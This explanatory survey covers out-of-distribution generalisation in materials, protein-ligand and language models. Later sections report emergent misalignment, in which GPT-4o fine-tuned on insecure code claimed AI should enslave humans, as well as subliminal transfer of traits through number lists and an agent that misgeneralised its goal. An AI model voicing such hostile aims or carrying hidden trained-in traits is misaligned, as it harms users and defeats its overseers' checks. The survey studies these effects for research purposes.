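| Held out | Test structures in covered regions | Accuracy |
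|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² for the other 24% |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% | Lower average error than on random test data |
| Elements of the fifth period | 93% | Good |

In 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* described GNoME, a set of graph networks that had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. It presented GNoME's accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements as an out-of-distribution ability that had emerged with scale. Li and colleagues instead regard this as interpolation, because most such crystals were in regions the training data covered, simple boosted trees had shown the same ability, and accuracy improved gradually as the training set grew. Under either interpretation, the predictions are equally useful to someone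 looking for five-element crystals.

The density calculation uses no energies from the test set, so it could have failed to separate good predictions from bad ones. For oxygen it separated them very well, which supports the similarity hypothesis. However, density tracked error only on average, and individual materials in dense regions could still have large errors. The embedding also comes from the trained model, and a model that does not capture an important property would place materials that differ in that property close together. The map would then show good coverage where the predictions are wrong.

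The density threshold of 0.001 is also somewhat arbitrary. Training data spread evenly over a map 20 units wide and 20 high have a density of 1/400, or 0.0025, which is above the threshold. If the map were 40 units each way, the density would be about 0.0006 and every point would count as outside. Li and colleagues used the same UMAP settings throughout, which helps, but figures such as 76% and 87% still depend on the threshold. Flattening the data to two dimensions can also hide gaps, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with the corners of a cube.

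### How a model encodes an element

A model can generalise to a new element only if it can relate that element to those in its training data. A one-hot code gives each element its own position in a list, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so magnesium is as far from calcium as it is from chlorine. ALIGNN and the tree models instead describe elements by properties such as electronegativity, period and group, which put magnesium close to calcium.

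LLM-Prop, a language model that reads written descriptions of crystals, did well on random test data but was the worst model in most tests where an element was left out of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it treats each element as a separate token, much like a one-hot code. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, found that replacing one-hot codes with physical properties significantly improved OOD predictions, especially when the training set was small. Li and colleagues also trained XGBoost on about 1,200 structures made from six metals, chromium to copper. It scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal they left out, compared with 0.93 on random test data.

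### When more data increased the error

More training data steadily reduced the error on structures with five or more elements, but not on materials outside the training region. For fluorine, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made already poor predictions worse. For hydrogen, in the largest database, the average error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million, while the error on familiar materials kept falling.

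When ALIGNN was trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free data, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero. With more data, the errors shifted towards overestimates. The added materials contained no hydrogen, so they probably strengthened patterns that hold for other elements but not for hydrogen. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training domain, but leave its root cause to future work. The effect is similar to the inverse correlations that Teney and colleagues found in image models.

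In-distribution accuracy also poorly predicted which model would do best on the hardest elements. A random forest, another tree method, had the largest average error on random materials from the main database but was the best or second-best model for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When the researchers held out crystal symmetries instead, the models' ranking closely followed their in-distribution accuracy. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) similarly concludes that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are not guaranteed to correlate strongly for every kind of shift in molecules.

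### Newer tests for materials

If holding out an element or a symmetry is often too easy a test, researchers need other ways to choose which materials to hold out. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 graph networks on 1,375 tasks built from six datasets. Some tasks hold out isolated materials with few neighbours, and others hold out whole clusters of similar ones. One new method clusters materials by the arrangement of atoms around each atom, which is close to the information graph networks use.

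No network was best on every task, and ALIGNN was still competitive with newer designs. The researchers also trained the networks to estimate their own uncertainty. In most tasks, the measure that tracked errors best combined this estimate with repeated predictions made while randomly switching off parts of the network. For five of the datasets, the researchers chose the number of clusters that produced the largest errors in the new test. That is a sensible way to find hard cases, but the average error then doesn't show how well models would do on a typical new material.

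### Sorting protein tests by similarity

Most drugs are small molecules that bind in a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 take a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called the ligand, and predict the three-dimensional shape of the two together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 experimentally determined complexes that became public after the models' training cutoff of September 2021.

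For each complex, the researchers searched the older structures for the closest match:

similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of the pocket that lines up with the pocket in the older structure. Ligand overlap measures how well the two bound ligands match in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket lines up and the overlap is 0.5, the similarity is 40%. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was on average within 2 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

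All four models did much better on complexes with higher similarity. The trend held when the researchers kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, and when they used a looser definition of success. About 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50%, so an average over the whole set is a poor measure of performance on unfamiliar complexes.

### Why similarity predicts success here

There is good evidence that the unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder to predict. A public review of the study's 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, suggested adding a comparison with physics-based methods, and the journal version has one. Škrinjar and colleagues tested docking software, which tries many positions for a ligand in a fixed protein structure and scores each with approximate physics. When given the true protein structure, the software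 succeeded about equally often at every level of similarity. The co-folding models, however, did not have the protein's correct shape.

They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar older structure, fitting the new ligand to it and making small adjustments. At high similarity, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged only the ligand's position. Copying works because the similarity measure is calculated using the correct answer, so a similarity of 90% means that an older structure already shows a similar ligand in nearly the right position in a similar pocket. Measures computed from inputs alone lack this information, and the usual cutoffs of 40% for protein sequences and 85% for ligands missed many close matches.

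The models usually found the right pocket and predicted most of its shape well, even for unfamiliar complexes. Their main difficulty was placing a ligand in a new position within a familiar pocket. They did better on ligands with many similar molecules in the training data, such as relatives of amino acids and nucleotides, which occur in many different proteins. When these ligands were excluded, success rose more linearly with similarity. Most drug-like molecules appear in few experimental structures, so a model has few examples of them binding in different pockets.

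Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions. Other researchers found support for this when they altered proteins so that the binding site was physically blocked, and co-folding models still confidently placed the ligand there. These predictions were wrong even though the altered proteins were very similar to the originals.

### More data, better inputs and newer models

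Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on over 25,000 more entries from the public archive of protein structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that these entries made more of the test complexes similar to the training data, but didn't noticeably improve success at a given level of similarity. Overall accuracy can therefore rise without better generalisation. For example, if success is 25% on unfamiliar complexes and 80% on familiar ones, moving a quarter of all tests from the unfamiliar group to the familiar one raises the average by about 14 percentage points.

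Giving a model more information about a protein can greatly improve its predictions even when the training data stay the same. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) tested Boltz-2 on 50 proteins with no close relatives in a standard collection of complexes and 50 from well-studied families. Given only each protein's own sequence, Boltz-2 succeeded on 2% of the isolated proteins and 66% of the well-studied ones. When it was also given an alignment, a set of related sequences from other organisms that shows which parts of a protein evolve together, its success rose to 46% on the isolated proteins and stayed at 66% on the others. The missing alignments therefore caused much of the original gap, but they can't explain the trend in Runs N' Poses, where every model already had alignments.

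Ligands in the lowest similarity range, below 20%, are still hard for open models. On 90 such ligands, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2, 21.1% for Protenix and 15.6% for OpenDDE. AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 were effectively level, since they differed by one ligand, or about 1.1 points.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that helped develop AlphaFold 3, has built a system called IsoDDE. In the same range of similarity, IsoDDE reached 50%, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International, so low similarity doesn't set a fixed limit on accuracy. The system is proprietary, and Scientific American reported that outside scientists have been left guessing how it achieved this. The similarity scores are also based only on structures that were public by September 2021,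 so they would understate how closely the tests resembled the training data of any model that used later or private data.

### Binding strength and protein families

Some models also predict how strongly a ligand binds. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues sorted about 19,000 complexes by the number of structures from the same protein family in the collection, and defined a gap:

gap = r(families with at least 301 structures) − r(families with one structure)

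Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength. The gap was 0.446 for Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model, and −0.082 on the same complexes for a random forest that had never trained on the family being tested. On families with five or fewer structures, the random forest did slightly better than Nesso-1 (r = 0.411 against 0.324).

A model can score well by recognising the protein family, without learning anything about binding. A model given only the protein, and so unable to distinguish one ligand from another, reached a correlation of about 0.64 when the researchers split the complexes at random, but only 0.25 to 0.33 when they held out whole families. The number of structures in a family is only a rough proxy for what a model was trained on, since it also reflects how popular and how easy to study a protein is.

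### When ligand similarity predicted little

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaFold 3's errors were hardly related to how closely a ligand's chemical structure matched that of the nearest training ligand. They used 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, Boltz-2 placed 53% and docking 40%.

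This conflicts with Runs N' Poses less than it may seem to, because the pocket was familiar in every test. All the ligands bound to one protein, Mac1, for which up to 326 earlier structures were public, and most of the ligands belonged to four chemical groups. Kim and colleagues also compared the ligands' chemical structures, not their positions in the pocket, so two molecules with a low similarity score could still bind in almost the same way. Boltz-2 had the latest training cutoff, and possibly more Mac1 structures to learn from, but was the least accurate of the three co-folding models.

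AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swings open, yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. This success didn't carry over to identifying which molecules really bind. Kim and colleagues tested this on molecules that docking had ranked highly for three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.61, compared with about 0.71 to 0.79 for the docking scores, although docking had an advantage because it had selected the molecules.

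### Agreement between repeated predictions

A chemist designing a new drug can't calculate the Runs N' Poses similarity, because it requires the ligand's true position. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested an alternative that needs only the model. Co-folding models start from random noise, so repeated runs can give different answers. For each complex, the researchers took 25 predictions and calculated

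CORE = 1 − average of min(δ, 2) / 2

where δ is the distance in ångströms from a prediction to each of its three nearest neighbours among the other 24. If those distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for every prediction, the score is 0.85. If they are all above 2, it is zero.

The table shows how well several measures separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, averaged over seven models.

| Measure | AUC | Needs the true position |
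|---|---|---|
| CORE score | 0.866 | No |
| Average distance between predictions | 0.848 | No |
| Runs N' Poses similarity | 0.771 | Yes |
| Model's confidence in the protein–ligand contact | 0.757 | No |

Similarity measures that a chemist could calculate in advance from the protein's sequence or the ligand's chemical structure did worse than the CORE score. When agreement was high and similarity low, 82.4% of predictions were correct (169 of 205), compared with 30.7% (65 of 212) when similarity was high and agreement low. Every model got all 25 predictions right for one complex with a similarity of 4.6%, while four of the six models tested on another complex, with a similarity of 90.2%, got none right.

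Broster and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns that the usual similarity measures don't capture. Agreement among a model's predictions depends on what that model has learned, so it can reflect those patterns without anyone having to identify them. But a model can give the same wrong answer 25 times, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. It may also become less useful as models improve, because a ligand can move between several positions in its pocket, and a model that correctly predicted all of them would get a low agreement score.

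## When training data do not settle how a model behaves on new inputs

Repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models, because training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Suppose two models differ only in their seeds and have the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but behave differently on the same new inputs. Any similarity measure computed from the data alone has the same value for both models, so it cannot predict how each one behaves.

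This argument puts a lower limit on the error of such forecasts. If the two models score 20% and 60% on the same out-of-distribution (OOD) test, any forecast based only on the data is off by at least 20 percentage points for one of them. With many models, the single forecast with the lowest root-mean-square error is their average accuracy, and that error equals the standard deviation of their accuracies. How much this limit matters in practice depends on how large that standard deviation is.

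### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the behaviour of BERT, an early language model, varies between training runs. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

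All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and on average two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of those pairs. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. A model that only checks for shared words will wrongly decide that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy in percent on five kinds of pair where this shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

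| How the first sentence misleads | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive verb | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Training on the same data made copies of the model behave alike on some kinds of input but not on others. For swapped subjects and objects, a forecast from the data alone would typically be wrong by at least 17 points. For passive verbs, this minimum error was 1 point, because nearly every copy made the same mistake.

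Small differences between seeds can come from the limited size of a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the test set's limited size. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66% on HANS either. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that handled these pairs well and those that relied on shared words were in separate regions of low training loss.

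### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same ID error. This is a problem when those models have different inductive biases. Underspecification differs from the X-ray case, where using differences between hospitals improved the ID score, so retraining would tend to produce the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right bias may score just as well as the others, but selecting models by ID score would not favour it.

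One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%. Which forecast the fitting procedure produces depends on the value of D at which it starts.

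D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
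| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better. But on ObjectNet they all lost about 50 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The seed explains almost none of that loss, so it might still be predictable from the data and the architecture. The results are also compatible with accuracy on the line, which isn't precise enough to distinguish between models with nearly the same ID accuracy.

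The same problem appeared in medicine. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors' errors on other British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their errors on people from other backgrounds. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from training.

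A theoretical result shows that two copies of a simplified network with a random first layer can have indistinguishable in-distribution errors, yet a small shift can triple the error of one and barely affect the other. This is a worst case, because the shift has to be chosen against a particular copy.

### What a game-playing agent learned to pursue

Training data can also leave a goal undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They distinguish this behaviour, which they call goal misgeneralisation, from a failure of capability,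 in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average, the agent's paths are more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a small grid world, when a simulated agent reliably went to the wrong place, the negative log-probabilities were 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which favours the agent explanation. When it got lost, they were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The calculation is impractical in complex environments.

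Unlike BERT's errors on swapped sentences, the CoinRun result was consistent across seeds. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and the learning algorithm favoured the second. Predicting this in advance requires knowing the learner's bias, as with the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks, and that bias can be hard to guess. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A similarity measure could have rated either object as closer to the yellow line, depending on whether it gave more weight to colour or shape.

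Even two parts of the same system can learn different rules from the same levels. The CoinRun agent had an actor network, which chose its moves, and a critic network, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and went through every time.

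Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Randomising 2% of levels changes some similarity measures much more than others. If random coins almost never land at the far end, the total variation distance to the test levels falls only from about 1 to 0.98, while the KL divergence D(Q‖P) falls from infinity to about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 50.

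### Insecure code and hostile answers

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers to questions unrelated to that task. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

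The 20% figure overstates how often this happened in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for the interesting behaviour they produced. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so learning to write code was not enough to cause it.

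Another control used insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes. If the effect disappeared there, the cause would have to include the context of the code as well as the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a study of open models found more misalignment in this condition than before fine-tuning. The paper's own tests didn't separate the two conditions either, so the results of this control are less clear than those of the control with secure code.

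Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to control for any general damage from fine-tuning. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other.

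The amount of training mattered too. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early prevented any detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Two models trained on the same examples can therefore behave differently because one was trained for longer.

Some reported effects depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges or thresholds scored the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few well-behaved examples, but much of this recovery came from a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

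### Distance from the fine-tuning data

One group of explanations holds that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already learned from human writing. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer an explanation based on similarity instead. They took the original model's internal activations for each test prompt and for the fine-tuning prompts, and calculated

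distance = 1 − cos(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the fine-tuning prompts)

They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and used another model to rate how evil the answers to 822 prompts were. Answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data were rated more evil. The rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

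This is good evidence that similarity matters even for an effect that looks unrelated to the training data. A measure based on wording alone would probably have missed this link. But the correlation compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. If the errors for individual prompts were independent, averaging 20 at a time would turn a correlation of about −0.23 into one of about −0.73. The reported correlation also comes from the network layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for an evil answer.

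Their other experiments are evidence against a single persona explaining every case. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as presenting advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, although the content stayed the same. In one model, the directions in activation space associated with misalignment were similar after medical and financial training (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated after medical and code training (−0.04). Distance also didn't predict how the answers would change when the researchers paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it. A direction fitted to known results from the fine-tuned models did better, but fitting it requires fine-tuning the models first.

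In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Each score was an average over 50 or 100 answers. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting the predictor required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

### Traits passed on through numbers

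Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
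3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" far more often than before. A person would see no connection between the number lists and the question about animals.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

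W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its size. In the test of a preference for wolves, 8.9% of the model Qwen's answers mentioned a wolf before training. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained.

The model's answer also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. With the same numbers, trained weights and question, it answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time when they kept that prompt and 0.9% when they restored Qwen's usual one.

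However, the seed for generating the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training on them. The lists therefore contain information about the trait, even if people can't see it. Other researchers found that the effect vanished when they excluded the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. A measure could identify those tokens if it used the models, but not if it only compared topics or wording.

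### Averages over seeds and signs inside the model

Average behaviour may still be predictable even though results vary between seeds. A forecast of 19% for BERT on swapped sentences would be right on average, which may be enough for someone comparing training methods but is less useful to someone who will deploy a single copy. Results also varied between seeds in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), where fine-tuning a model's response style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and was the only one clearly different from zero.

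Predicting a particular copy requires information about that copy. Label-free estimators get it from the model's outputs on the new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked inside 270 small networks and used only familiar inputs. The networks classified strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data:

- Equal count: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
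- Nesting: the counts are equal, and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right.

The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but they are not properly nested. Training contained no such strings, so a network could classify every training example correctly by checking either equal count or nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but on the new strings some followed the equal-count rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few classified them by the first bracket alone.

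The researchers examined each network's attention, which determines how much weight the network gives each bracket. In some networks, part of the attention reliably distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. The pattern helped predict this behaviour even when it didn't cause it. When the researchers evened out the attention, some networks followed the rule less closely and others more closely.

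This directly answers the argument from seeds, because the forecast differs between models with the same training data and ID accuracy. But the researchers already knew which rules the networks might learn, and they had hundreds of networks to compare. They say that both conditions may fail for real-world models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for methods that examine a model's internals.

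### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

A developer would ideally know what a dataset will do to a model before training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a way to simulate this. They run the original model on the training examples, average its internal activations, and add a multiple of that average to the activations for a test question:

new activation = original activation + α × average activation for the training data

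The multiple α sets the strength of the simulated training. The tests used datasets that looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
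| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, but far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. They did better than searching the data for keywords or asking a language model to inspect it, neither of which found anything. Making the forecasts took about 20% of the computing time needed for fine-tuning. However, the researchers chose the best result over a range of values of α, so forecasts made with α fixed in advance might be worse.

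The method also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers. For insecure code, it predicted a rate of 44.85%, and the actual rate rose from 40.75% to 45.40%. But secure code raised the rate even more, to 47.85%, so this test did not isolate an effect of insecure code. For a set of ordinary instructions with no safety content, the forecast of 52.10% was well above the actual rate of 44.85%.

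Another approach trains a model to predict how it would generalise after fine-tuning. One research team fine-tuned copies of a model on different datasets and recorded their answers to questions on other subjects. They then trained the original model to give those answers when given only a few examples from the corresponding dataset. The team added this training because simply putting examples in the prompt is a poor substitute for fine-tuning in out-of-distribution cases and often fails to reproduce emergent misalignment.

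The experiment used 100 kinds of advice, such as career and financial advice, and kept half of them out of this training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, forecasts of how harmful the answers would be were more accurate than the untrained model's forecasts and than estimates that ignored either the training subject or the test subject. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the forecasts were less accurate than those simpler estimates. The method also worked fairly well on a 14-billion-parameter model for links between everyday preferences, such as wanting to be an artist and handling stress through creative activities.

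A person could have guessed many of these links, so the results don't show that a model can predict effects that would surprise people. For a harder test, the team tried to create surprising effects using historical figures, personas and reversed facts, but couldn't produce any in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

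## Arguments that scientific discovery is beyond pattern-matching

Training data often leave open what a model will do on new inputs. Many critics still think the data set a firm limit: a system that learns from past data can't make scientific discoveries, because a discovery goes beyond past data. If they are right, one could forecast failure on a whole class of tasks without testing any model. The argument has three steps:

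1. A machine learner fits patterns in past data.
2. A discovery departs from the patterns in past data.
3. So a machine learner can't make a discovery.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that everything a learner produces keeps to the patterns it fitted, because step 1 is about training and step 3 is about what a trained system can produce. Whether that premise is true depends on what "pattern", "past data" and "novel" mean, and their meanings tend to change between the steps.

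In a narrow sense, a pattern is a fact about which words or pixels tend to occur together. Step 1 is then doubtful for any model that has learned methods, such as the language models that Ruis and colleagues found learning how to calculate a slope from documents that demonstrate it. In a broad sense, methods are patterns too, but then step 2 is doubtful, because people can make discoveries by applying a familiar method to a new problem.

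"Past data" in step 1 usually means text that people wrote before training began. A system that runs experiments or checks its own attempts also gets data that didn't exist before training. If "past data" includes these results as soon as they arrive, then many human discoveries also fit past data.

"Novel" can mean new to the learner or new to history. The product of two random 30-digit numbers is almost certainly new to history, but nobody would call it a discovery. Lying outside the convex hull of the training data is no better a test of discovery, since most ordinary photographs lie outside it. Step 2 requires "novel" to mean something like "unsupported by current theory", while the missing premise requires it to mean "something the learner could not produce". A learner can produce a claim that current theory does not support.

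The simple argument would also rule out human discoveries, because people learn from the past too. To fix it, proponents have to name something that people have and machine learners lack.

### Abduction and Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, says the missing ability is abduction. He uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which beans can illustrate:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
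|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | All beans in this bag are white, and these came from it, so these are white |
| Induction | Cases and results | A rule | These beans came from this bag and are white, so all beans in it are white |
| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | All beans in this bag are white, and these are white, so they came from this bag |

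Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, in which he includes proving open problems in mathematics. But he calls them "structurally incapable" of the abductive step that Einstein described as a jump from experience to axioms.

Zahavy's evidence is Einstein's route to general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When Einstein began in 1907, Newton's theory faced no crisis. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than the theory predicted, but astronomers blamed an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce, so Zahavy rules out induction. He also rules out deduction,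 because it starts from axioms and can't supply them.

Einstein found his key axiom, the equivalence principle, by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in deep space, who would see dropped objects seem to fall. Zahavy argues that Einstein drew on remembered bodily sensations to identify acceleration with gravity, and that a language model has no such sensations.

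The argument about prediction error is mistaken because a model that needs an error signal during training can later work on problems for which it never received one. Newton's theory predicts planetary orbits so accurately that a system couldn't reach general relativity by fitting curves to them, but that accuracy wouldn't stop a system that had learned to look for conflicts between theories.

Zahavy himself describes such a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields. He thinks an AI could plausibly have spotted an inconsistency of this kind, and he counts it as deduction to propose a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's equations. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also well known, though Newton's theory accommodated it without explaining it. The remaining step, from these clues to the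 equivalence principle, is much smaller than the lack of data suggests.

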